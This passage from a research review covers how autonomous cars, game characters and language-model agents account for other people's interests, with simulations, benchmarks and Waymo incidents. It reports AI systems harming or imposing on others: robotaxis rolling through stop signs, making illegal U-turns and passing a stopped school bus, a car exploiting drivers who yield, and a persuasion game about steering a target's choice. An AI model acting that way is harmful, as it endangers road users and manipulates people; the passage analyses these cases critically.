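where C_self is the car's own cost, C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had in an alternative world. The difference measures how much worse off the car makes the driver. The weight λ can be anything from zero upwards. The researchers suggest setting it higher than human drivers do, particularly when the car has no passengers.

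Something has to define the alternative world, and they tried three versions:

- The car is absent, and the driver has the road to themselves.
- The car is fully helpful, and chooses its movements to minimise the driver's cost.
- The car carries on as before, for instance at its current speed, and the driver makes the best of it.

In a lane change, all three give the same result, because the driver continues at the same speed in each. In simulation, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged in front, so the human braked less. When the two cars started slightly faster, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind. A selfish car also turned left across an oncoming driver and forced them to brake. The courteous one waited in the middle of the junction until the driver had passed.

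The versions of courtesy lead to different behavior when a human wants to turn right and the automated car is coming straight on from their left. If the car were absent or fully helpful, the human would turn at once. If it carried on as before, the human would have to slow down and let it pass. In simulation, the car slowed down and let the human go first when its courtesy was measured against either of the first two cases, but went first when the third was used.

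An example with invented costs shows why. Suppose the car's cost is 2 if it goes first and 5 if it slows down. The human's cost is 6 if the car goes first, 2 if the car slows down, and 1 if there is no car.

| Alternative world | C_alt | Car's total if it goes first | Car's total if it slows down | When the car slows down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 1 | 2 + 5λ | 5 + λ | λ above 0.75 |
| Car fully helpful | 2 | 2 + 4λ | 5 | λ above 0.75 |
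| Car carries on | 6 | 2 | 5 | Never |

With the third baseline, the car would go first no matter how large λ was. The human is already expected to wait, so making them wait adds no cost, and sparing them the wait earns the car no credit because the formula cuts off negative values at zero. Without that cut-off, the total for slowing down would be 5 − 4λ, and the car would again yield at any λ above 0.75.

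The baseline, C_alt, affects the car's choice only through the cut-off. It is the same for every plan the car compares, so subtracting it cannot change their order. With the fully helpful baseline, the driver can never do better than C_alt, so the cut-off never applies and the courtesy term is a plain weight on the driver's cost. Sun and colleagues rejected a plain weight because it would penalise the car for costs it had not caused and might make it too cautious. But a cost the car cannot affect adds the same amount to every plan, so it gives the car no reason to be cautious.

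Their other argument for the cut-off is better. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, so a courteous car should give more weight to not making drivers worse off than to doing them favours. But it is hard to decide what counts as a favour. A human waiting at a stop sign on a side road has to give way, so letting them out is a favour. If the human has priority, though, the "carrying on" baseline lets the car take their turn without penalty. The baseline is used in place of a rule about who is entitled to go first, but it depends only on what the car was doing a moment earlier.

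The formula also protects only the people it includes. In another simulation, an obstruction forced the automated car, with a third vehicle behind it, to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. With a high λ for the human and no weight on the third vehicle, the automated car backed up to block that vehicle until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues call this "truly collaborative behavior", though they doubt it is practical on real roads. The blocked vehicle in their simulation did not represent a human driver. If it had, the automated car would have been very considerate to one driver by obstructing another whose interests it gave no weight.

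Human drivers also seem to take some account of each other's costs. Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes from camera recordings of Interstate 80 in California. From 100 of them, they learned one cost function with a courtesy term and one without, then used both to predict the other 53. The function with the courtesy term predicted trajectories closer to the real ones, with larger gaps for the driver behind. The result on the other 53 matters most because an extra term will always fit the training data at least as well. This is decent evidence of courtesy, although a large gap also protects the driver who is merging, so courtesy and caution are hard to tell apart in these data. Sun and colleagues also warn against just copying the human λ, since people may want automated cars to be more considerate than human drivers.

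### Estimating how selfish other drivers are

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how somebody divides rewards between themselves and another person. They write it as an angle φ. A driver's utility is

g = cos(φ) × (reward to self) + sin(φ) × (reward to the other)

At 0° the driver is egoistic and only their own reward counts. At 45° both rewards count equally and the driver is called prosocial, and at 90° only the other person's reward counts. Dividing the formula by cos(φ) shows that, below 90°, the angle is equivalent to the weight on others, with λ = tan(φ). Negative angles describe competitive drivers. At −45°, λ is −1, and the driver would accept a small loss to inflict a larger one on someone else.

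In Sadigh's model, the car leads and the human driver follows, but on real roads it is often unclear who is leading. Schwarting and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which each driver's plan is the best response to the others' plans. To estimate a driver's angle, φ, the software predicts what the driver would do at various values of φ and compares those predictions with what the driver does. If an oncoming driver brakes where an egoist would have kept going, the estimate shifts towards prosocial.

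They tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The errors below are mean squared errors in position, relative to the first method.

| How the method predicts the drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| Each treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.0 |
| Drivers respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| Drivers respond to each other, each with the best fixed angle | 0.821 |
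| Drivers respond to each other, with angles updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The full method reduced the squared error by about 25%, which means the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by about 13%. Most of the gain came from the angles. Letting the drivers respond to each other while assuming that all of them were selfish reduced the squared error by only about 5%.

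The angle probably doesn't measure anything as stable as a driver's character. In one merge, the driver in the target lane looked egoistic after two seconds, more prosocial after five, as they dropped back to let the other car in, and egoistic again once it had merged. Merging drivers also scored as more competitive than the others, which may reflect their situation as much as their personalities. A driver who drops back because they are daydreaming would presumably get a prosocial score too, though none of these problems matters much for predicting what a driver will do in the next few seconds.

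Estimating how selfish other people are is different from being considerate, and Schwarting and colleagues' algorithm handles them in separate steps. It first updates its estimates for the other drivers, then chooses an angle for the car itself. The researchers say that a prosocial angle may be desirable for a cooperative car, but that the angle could also change with the situation, for instance to make the car more competitive during merges.

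A completely selfish car could benefit from estimates of how altruistic other drivers are. In a simulated left turn across traffic, the automated car waits for two egoistic drivers to pass, then turns in front of an altruistic one, who slows down for it. This is sensible, and the altruist in the simulation is happy to help. But a car that can identify the drivers who will give way can also impose only on them, and more accurate estimates make that easier.

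Influence can also benefit other drivers. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes work on automated cars that take a longer route so that a busy road flows better. In traffic simulations, the average delay with altruistic cars in the best arrangement of routes was about a quarter of the delay with selfish cars in the worst. Trips take longer for passengers in the altruistic cars, so somebody has to persuade or compensate them.

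### Robotaxis become assertive

By late 2025, self-driving cars were driving assertively on city streets as well as in simulators. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro hacia una mayor agresividad* (2025) lists illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs among the behaviours people had noticed, and NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) adds abrupt lane changes.

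One pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, told The Wall Street Journal that when he crossed in front of a Waymo, it began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end. If a planner counts only collisions, waiting longer at that point has no benefit, because the path is clear. Schreiber was taken aback and guessed correctly that the company had changed the programming, but his experience does not show what the change was. The company could have reduced the planner's penalty for passing close to people, increased its penalty for delay, or improved its predictions of where pedestrians will go. Any of these could make a car pull away sooner.

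Ludwick told The Wall Street Journal that Waymo needed to make its cars more assertive to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. One resident once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She now takes Waymos downtown without hesitation. A car that won't pull round such an obstruction also delays everyone behind it, who did not choose to ride in it.

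Hesitation can be dangerous as well. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents from the early years of testing in California, which found that human drivers had rear-ended the automated car in 57% of crashes, often because it did something they hadn't expected. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a car that waits a full three seconds at every stop sign and leaves other drivers wondering why it isn't moving. They add that they are not advising automated cars to break traffic rules.

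People may also take advantage of a car that always gives way. TRL's *GATEway Project* put sixty people in a driving simulator with automated vehicles to examine whether drivers might change their behaviour if they knew the vehicles were cautious and law-abiding. If drivers responded by pulling out in front, the cautious car would wait even longer. Occasionally refusing to yield could then discourage drivers from pulling out, as well as save the car a few seconds.

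The first objection to assertive driving is that the passenger saves time while other people, who have no way to choose the setting, brake, wait or get a fright. The car's plan also depends on those people noticing it and reacting in time. A distracted driver or a pedestrian with poor eyesight may do neither, and a pedestrian who fails to react can lose far more than the passenger stands to gain. A software update can also give thousands of cars the habit of pushing in overnight, whereas a human driver with the same habit bothers a few people a day.

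A robotaxi can vary how assertively it drives. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared three automated cars at ambiguous junctions in a virtual-reality driving simulator: one always yielded, one never did, and one responded to the other driver's behaviour in ways learned from human interactions. Drivers had significantly better experiences with the responsive car. This supports adapting to people, but the study measured how the encounters felt to drivers, which isn't enough to determine how often a robotaxi should go first.

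Some situations should not be open to negotiation. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Waymo filed a software recall that December and told the regulator that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the filing reported no collisions, and the documented incidents occurred in Austin as well as Atlanta.

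Incidents continued after the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator's filing, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and puts a majority of them after the fix. The incident rate may still have fallen, because the period after the fix lasted almost a year and Waymo was expanding quickly, reaching 15 US cities by August 2026 according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether it did without the total number of incidents and the distance driven. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and the query is not a finding of fault.

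No one has shown that the more assertive programming caused the school-bus incidents. The cars may have failed to recognise the bus's signals, or recognised them and responded wrongly, and the regulator is examining the cause as part of its query. Whatever the cause, a courtesy term would be the wrong remedy. It works by predicting how a particular person will respond and how much that response will inconvenience them, but the car's model may not include a child hidden behind a bus. The law requires every driver to stop, whether or not a child is visible and however long the delay.

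## Other characters in video games

A video game controls most of its own characters and can look up where each of them is about to go, whereas a self-driving car has to guess what the driver in the next lane will do. For a long time, most games made little use of this information. *Cooperative Pathfinding* (Silver, 2005) describes the method that was then standard in the industry, Local Repair A*. Each character uses A* to find its own shortest path and ignores everybody except its immediate neighbours. When it is about to walk into an occupied cell, it searches again from its current position.

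### Two characters in a corridor

Suppose a corridor is one cell wide and five cells long, with an alcove beside cell 4. Character A starts in cell 1 and wants to reach cell 5, while B starts in cell 5 and wants to reach cell 1. After one step, A is in cell 2, B is in cell 4, and both need cell 3. If A gets there first, each searches again with the other's cell blocked. Neither finds a route, so both are stuck. B could let A pass by stepping into the alcove, but the alcove is a dead end, so it is not on any path to cell 1.

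Game developers usually add a workaround for these jams. Silver's version of the method adds random noise to a character's distance estimates every time it has to reroute, so that the character might wander out of the jam. In a bottleneck, this leaves a crowd of characters milling around, which looks unintelligent to players.

Planning for all the characters at once would solve the problem, but the search becomes too large as characters are added. Two characters on a grid of 32 by 32 cells have about a million joint positions, and each further character multiplies that by about a thousand. Silver's alternative, Cooperative A*, plans each character's route in turn, through time as well as space. The software enters each planned route in a reservation table, which records the cell the character will occupy at each moment. Characters that plan later can't enter a cell at the moment it is reserved,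 but they can use it before or after. They can also wait, which the search counts the same as a step.

In the corridor, A plans first and reserves cells 1 to 5 at times 0 to 4. B's search then finds a way through. B steps to cell 4, enters the alcove, waits one turn while A passes, and walks on to cell 1. It arrives at time 7 instead of time 4.

B's objective gives no weight to A's delay, even though this looks considerate. B treats A as a moving obstacle whose path is known exactly, and the reservation constrains B's plan. A's search doesn't take B into account. The planning order therefore determines who gives way, and a bad order can leave an agent with no plan. If B plans first and reserves the corridor, A cannot reach the alcove in time and finds no route.

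With the alcove beside cell 3, both planning orders fail. Whichever character plans first reserves cell 3 at time 2, which is the earliest the other could get there. The problem would be easy if the first character arrived one turn late, but its search only minimises its own path. Silver acknowledges that Cooperative A* can't solve problems in which one agent's best route rules out every route for another.

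A later version in the same paper plans a limited number of steps ahead, then replans, and changes the order so that every character sometimes has top priority. Characters also keep planning after they arrive, so one standing in a narrow passage can move off its destination to let others through. Silver tested the methods on ten maze-like maps with obstacles in a fifth of the cells. In crowded maps, about 20% of characters using Local Repair A* failed to reach their destinations within 100 turns. When characters used the new version and planned 16 steps ahead, fewer than 2% failed, even with 100 characters on the map.

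Cooperative pathfinding depends on knowing every agent's route in advance. Silver distinguishes it from non-cooperative pathfinding, where agents have to predict each other's movements, and antagonistic pathfinding, where they try to stop each other. A human player doesn't enter a route in the reservation table, so the game's characters have to predict the player's movements, much as a robot does with pedestrians.

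### Relationships as path costs

Silver's characters have destinations but no opinions of each other. In Sturtevant's model, a character's route also depends on its relationship with another character, called the target. The two penalties that he added to the length of each step are a perception cost, c_p, and a personal-space cost, c_ps:

c_p = k1 × max(−P × cos(Δ × k2), 0) / d

c_ps = min(|CP − d| / k3, k4)

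The symbols mean the following:

- d is the distance between the moving character and the target.
- Δ is the character's angle from the direction in which the target is facing, so it is 0° directly in front and 180° directly behind.
- P, from −1 to 1, is how much the character wants the target to see it. A negative value means that it wants to go unseen.
- CP is the distance at which the character would like to pass the target.
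- k1 sets the strength of the perception cost, and k2 widens or narrows the target's field of view.
- k3 sets the tolerance for departures from the preferred distance, and k4 caps their cost.

In his first example, Sturtevant set k1 to 10, k2 to 1, k3 to 2, k4 to 1 and CP to 5. For a character that mildly wants to avoid notice, with P = −0.2, a step five cells in front of the target has a perception cost of 10 × 0.2 / 5, or 0.4. Behind the target, the cosine is negative, so the formula sets the cost to zero.

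| Position relative to the target | Perception cost | Personal-space cost | Total for a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cells in front | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 cells behind | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 cells in front | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 5 cells behind | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 cells in front | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 cells behind | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At a distance of two cells, |5 − 2| / 2 is 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1. Because of the cap, the personal-space cost is the same anywhere at least two cells nearer or farther than the preferred distance, so it is no higher right beside the target than across the map. The steps with the lowest cost are on a ring five cells from the target, and even a character meant to go unseen is drawn towards that ring. In Sturtevant's demonstration, the character passed the target at a distance of five cells, in front when P was 0.2 and behind when it was −0.2.

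The formula also determines how far out of its way the character will go. Walking a half-circle in front of the target adds perception costs of about 2 × k1 × |P|, or 4 in this example. The radius makes no difference, because a wider half-circle has more steps but each adds less cost. The character therefore goes behind the target if doing so adds less than about 4 to its other costs. Small changes can change the route. In another of Sturtevant's examples, a character took the shortest path to a target, but when it started one cell farther away, it took a longer route that kept it better hidden.

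Sturtevant notes that two lovers embracing and two rivals arguing can both start with one person conspicuously moving very close to the other. The formula gives both approaches the same score because it covers only the mover's wishes, though the person being approached would presumably care a great deal about the difference.

A designer could include the target's wishes by adding a second personal-space cost, based on the distance the target would prefer and multiplied by λ. Suppose the character wants to be two cells away and the target prefers eight. The two costs add up to λ at two cells and to 1 at eight cells, so the character chooses eight cells over two only if λ is above 1. With Sturtevant's cap, the total halfway between them would be 1 + λ, which is higher than at either distance.

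The target in the model also never reacts. A character with P = 1, which strongly prefers to be seen, has perception costs of 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10 as it approaches from directly behind, starting five cells away, for a total of about 23. Sturtevant's unused "cry out" action could remove this cost by making the target turn round, perhaps at the cost of a single step. But to find that plan, the search would have to track the target's changing direction as well as the character's position and heading.

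Sturtevant acknowledged that the model's constants need tuning and that it slows the search. If A* estimates the remaining cost from distance alone, the estimate becomes less accurate as the relationship costs grow, so the search examines more cells. He thought long routes would take too much computation unless the map was simplified. Players might also fail to notice why a character took a detour, or conclude that it was stupid. He therefore recommended using the technique sparingly, at moments when players would appreciate it. He had not yet deployed it in a game.

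### How language models see Pokémon characters

In role-playing games such as *Pokémon*, the player has to talk to other characters to make progress. In the early games, which take place on a grid of tiles, the player starts a conversation by standing next to a character, facing them and pressing the A button. The characters are scripted and have no interests of their own, so the weight on others doesn't matter here. But a character who blocks a path can also be the only source of a fact or an item that the player needs, so the games are a useful test of whether a language-model agent treats characters as more than obstacles.

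*Pokémon Red* (2026), an analysis of the game's code, explains that the game detects walls by tile type and characters by the distance between two sprites, the small images that represent characters on the screen. A map made only from the list of walkable tiles would therefore show a cell occupied by a character as free.

A language model receives information, memory and tools through software called a harness. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared several harnesses as they were when they first became popular.

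| System | What the model receives about its surroundings | Help with routes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, location, walkable tiles | Pathfinder |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, location, tile colours | Minimap that the model builds itself |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Screenshot, object positions, tile properties | Pathfinder agent and tools that the model writes itself |
| Nunu AI | Screenshot and full game state, including characters | Navigation and planning tools |

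In these systems, one component plans the routes and another handles the conversations. *claude plays pokemon*, a description of the first version of Claude's harness, explains that the model names a cell on the screen and the navigator finds the shortest walkable route and presses the buttons. Gemini's pathfinder is a second copy of the model, instructed to simulate a search algorithm in its reasoning, according to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A team called Deepest built another pathfinder for the competition that Karten and colleagues ran. It uses A*, accounts for one-way ledges and has "dynamic NPC collision avoidance", where NPC means non-player character.

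Representing a character as an obstacle is right for walking, but a pathfinder that avoids characters can at most bring the player to a neighbouring cell. The language model has to decide to talk to the character, choose the cell, and then turn and press A. Some harnesses make this easier by naming conversations as goals. The instructions for *Pokémon Red* in *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of language models on video games, list "Talk to Oak" as an example subtask, alongside exploring a route.

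### When there is no need to listen

Karten and colleagues' competition scored agents on how quickly they reached the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald*. The winning entry, Heatz, used a language model to write a script for each stage of the route, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them through reinforcement learning. The paper's example of such a script, for leaving a house, presses A if a dialogue box is open and down otherwise, so it treats conversation as just another delay.

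This is reasonable in a race over a familiar route. Heatz finished in 40 minutes, compared with 18 for an expert human and 82 for average players. Deepest also did not need to learn its route from the characters, because its designers gave the model a guidebook covering where to go and which Pokémon to choose. It completed the route in 649 actions, the fewest of any finisher.

Hamburg PokéRunners, the second-placed team, rewarded its agent for reaching milestones, exploring, winning badges and several other achievements, but had no separate reward for talking to anyone. The team also tried penalising each step, but dropped the penalty after the agent fell back on safe behaviour and stopped making progress. A step penalty can therefore discourage exploration as well as conversation, at least while an agent is still learning.

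A model that remembers a walkthrough gains nothing by asking where an item is, but for an agent that doesn't know the way, a rough calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose the item is in one of four buildings, all equally likely, and each takes 30 steps to check. Searching them one by one takes 75 steps on average. If a character tells the agent which building it is, the search takes 30 steps, so the information is worth up to 45. If only one character in ten knows the answer, asking a random character is worth up to 4.5 steps.

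Conversations can also trigger events. A character may hand over an item or unblock a road only after the player has talked to them, even if the player already knows what they will say. An agent can therefore know the whole route and still get stuck because it skipped a conversation.

### Missed conversations

This may be what happened to an early version of Claude. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, an article about Anthropic's *Pokémon Red* livestream, reports that one of the more promising runs ended after Claude failed to recognise that it had to talk to a character named Bill and went round in circles. Gemini needed help with a different conversation. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), an account by the project's developer, says that the only specific hint he gave during the first run was to talk to a member of the villainous Team Rocket twice to get a key.

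Even if a model realises that talking to a character might help, it still has to find the character and remember what it learned. The early models were bad at both, so their failure to benefit from conversations doesn't show that they undervalued them. Claude often mistook its own character for somebody else, took an ordinary house for a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, and went back to trainers it had already beaten. David Hershey, who led the Claude project, gave it a way to read the game's memory so that misreading the screen would confuse it less. In one run, Claude deleted all its notes about a cave because it wrongly believed it had got through.

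Claude did use some of what characters told it. At one point its notes included a plan to look for Team Rocket activity that somebody in a Pokémon Center had mentioned. The run that ended at Bill is the best evidence that Claude undervalued conversation, but Engadget's account doesn't establish whether Claude decided against talking to him or never worked out that he mattered. The Team Rocket case is even weaker evidence, because the developer describes having to talk to someone twice as a bug, which the game's makers fixed in a later edition, and most players would expect a second conversation to repeat the first.

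Karten and colleagues found that models without a harness made practically no progress in *Emerald*. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue loops. Greater willingness to talk would not have helped with the loops, because getting stuck in dialogue is a different problem from avoiding it.

### Later models and an unfamiliar game

Later models did much better. By early 2026, models had finished *Red*, *Blue*, *Crystal* and *Emerald* with various harnesses, according to Karten and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 406 hours to finish *Blue*, and GPT-5 finished *Red* in 6,470 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then completed *FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only vision, according to *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*. Players have to talk to certain characters to finish these games, so the models must have done so. But the games are decades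 old and walkthroughs are widely available, so the models may have remembered whom to talk to instead of working it out.

*The Brave Wanderer* (2026), a blog post about the same model, tested it on a game it was unlikely to know, a Chinese translation of a fan-made *Pokémon* game that had come out that January. Claude Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes each turn, and could take up to 2,000 actions. With the same set-up in *FireRed*, it had won the first badge, which takes a person about two and a half to three hours. In the unfamiliar game, it got about as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes.

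Judging by its logs, the model talked to other characters too often, if anything. It kept a checklist of characters to interview, and its logs from the fan-made game contain 34 records of repeated dialogue, compared with 6 for *FireRed*. These counts are rough, because a few of the repeats were deliberate and a question about surfing that appears 11 times in the logs was a prompt at the water's edge, not a character speaking. The fan-made game also has a more difficult map, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

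The model lacked a reliable sense of where anyone was. Early in the run, it stood in front of a building that it described as "PokeCenter-like" and walked on. Almost five hours later, it received a quest involving a chef and correctly noted that he was at the Pokémon Center on Island 5. It then went back to the base where it had started. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing in its notes how to reach the town. It had taken part in the conversation, understood it and written down where the chef was, but couldn't connect that to a place it had already visited.

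After repeated conversations, the model also wrote that if the same dialogue keeps looping, it should "go another way". This is good advice in most of the game and would probably have saved some of the wasted turns. But an agent that always followed it might have walked away from the Team Rocket member who handed over the key only the second time the player talked to him.

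## Working with a partner in cooking and negotiation games

A robot can usually cross a cafeteria without help, but in some games an agent needs a partner's help to do well, so it has to work out what the partner is about to do. Researchers use these games to examine whether an agent models its partner as someone with their own plans.

### The Overcooked kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the tests lasted 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

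The five kitchen layouts posed different problems:

- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others.
- In Coordination Ring, they have to get round a loop without blocking each other.
- In Forced Coordination, neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions over a counter works better than carrying them round it.

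A common way to train game-playing agents is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Let J(π, ρ) be the average score when a cook using strategy π works with one using strategy ρ. Self-play searches for the strategy with the highest J(π, π), but it never measures J(π, H), the score that matters when the partner is a human, H.

Assuming that the other player will play perfectly does less harm in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent chooses a move worth 3 points, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent tries for 8 points, which it gets only if its partner makes the best reply. If the partner makes a mistake, the agent gets 1, the worst possible result.

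The self-play agents made this kind of error in the kitchen. They had a detailed model of their partner, but it was based on their own behavior. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot, while humans used both. An agent would wait for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot while the human was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually expected everyone to go round in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

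### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of humans for each layout. They trained two neural networks to imitate human play, each on a separate half of the data. One served as a practice partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests.

| Agent | Method | Result with the stand-in human |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Reinforcement learning with copies of itself | Far below its score with itself |
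| Population-based training | Reinforcement learning with a changing group of agents | Far below its score with itself |
| Coupled planner | Searches for the best joint plan, takes one step, then replans | Far below its score with itself |
| Imitator | Copies human play | Tended to fall between self-play and the human-model learner |
| Human-model learner | Reinforcement learning with the practice partner | Much better than self-play |
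| Human-model planner | Searches for a plan using the practice partner's predicted moves | Got stuck in loops |

Planning was feasible on only two layouts. The coupled planner's score dropped largely because its plans assumed optimal movement, and people play much more slowly. The human-model planner did well when its model was an exact copy of the human stand-in, but not when its model was the slightly different practice partner. The learner performed better with that same imperfect model.

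Sixty people then played all five layouts, each paired with one type of agent. The human-model learner scored higher than both self-play and population-based training on three layouts and about as well as the better of them on the other two. The overall difference was significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01) but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which would have raised those teams' scores. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup kept trying to go through the top right corner even when someone was standing there, and people noticed and kept clear.

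The human-model learner was the better partner even though its training treated the human as part of the environment. Its practice partner's moves were part of the rules for how the kitchen changed at each step, like the soup's cooking time. The learner adapted to people, often letting them choose the route when it carried onions. But when it was taking a plate to a pot, it kept to the shorter path even if a human was in the way. Both habits make sense for an agent maximising the number of soups. Since the two cooks share one score, the experiment can't show whether the agent would give the human's interests any weight if they differed from its own.

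*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. The agent had trained with a varied pool of self-play partners, but all of them had learned to make onion soup. It ignored the human's moves towards the tomatoes and added onions, which spoiled the human's soup and produced mixtures worth no points. The agent also lost points, so its behavior more likely came from never having trained with such a partner than from a lack of consideration. The paper adds partners with different tastes to the training pool. This makes a tomato lover easier to predict, but the agent still has no reason to accommodate that taste unless it affects the agent's reward.

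More recent kitchen agents adapt to strangers during the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains an agent to respond to many strategies and to work out which one a new partner is using. The agent outperformed earlier methods in a demanding version of the game and also worked with human partners it had not met. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) exposes its agent to a variety of imperfect partners, which helped when 40 people played with it. That study also counted collisions per delivery, which reflect what a partner has to put up with better than the number of soups does.

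A good score does not prove that an agent models its partner, because some habits work with almost any partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) therefore tests this more directly, by having the agent predict the next state of the kitchen and checking whether the prediction includes what the partner actually does, such as putting an onion in the pot.

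### Language models and unfamiliar partners

Language models can play such games from a written description, without practising with copies of themselves. A popular test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. The team tries to play cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. Earlier agents that learned through self-play scored about 24 in two-player games but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Some had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a human would not immediately understand.

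*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on Hanabi as well as planning puzzles, board games and negotiation. At Hanabi, the best model overall, OpenAI's o1, averaged 16.4 points with two players and 14.2 with five. In 54,977 games played by humans, scores were typically between 15 and 25, and the researchers reported that no model came close to even the first quartile of human scores. In February 2026, the leaderboard on SPIN-Bench's website still ranked o1 first, with an overall score of 49.8, and o4-mini second, with 45.7. It listed no models newer than spring 2025, so it does not show what current models can do.

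The scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and found that DeepSeek R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games with a simple prompt, compared with 6 in SPIN-Bench. That gap is larger than most of the differences between leading models. The best models in the study averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced humans. Teams that mixed models reliably scored between what the stronger and weaker models scored when playing with copies of themselves. Language models therefore seem less dependent on private codes than the earlier Hanabi agents.

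They can still invent such codes. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used very small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* to find out why models fail with partners they have not met. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light as a signal at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game and take a point or less.

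The light helps only if both players give it the same meaning. If Alice thinks that Bob will guess, and that he shares her code with probability p, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, on average. Removing the wall is worth 5 for certain, so she should signal only if p is above 0.75. The players have not agreed on anything in advance, so p is about a half and she should remove the wall.

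Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any code would be arbitrary but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "on" naturally meant dog. Several other models switched the light on whichever animal they saw, which gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, most did worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals.

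This resembles the self-play agents' mistake, since each model treats its own convention as the obvious one. Newer models do not reliably avoid it. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players the same written principles for coordinating with strangers did help, and they then consistently took the safe 5 points. Hayler and colleagues caution that the original failures could come from overlooking the lack of a shared code as well as from poor reasoning about the partner's beliefs.

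### Asking what the other person wants

In a conversation, an agent can ask instead of guessing, which is a better option. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models ask. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Most tests of it involve predicting what a character in a story will do. Planning theory of mind means using that understanding to change what somebody believes and does.

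In the game MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target doesn't know four of them and has its own likes and dislikes. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target prefers C. The persuader might succeed by revealing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C reduces safety, which the target dislikes. But if the persuader also reveals the advantages of B, the target chooses B.

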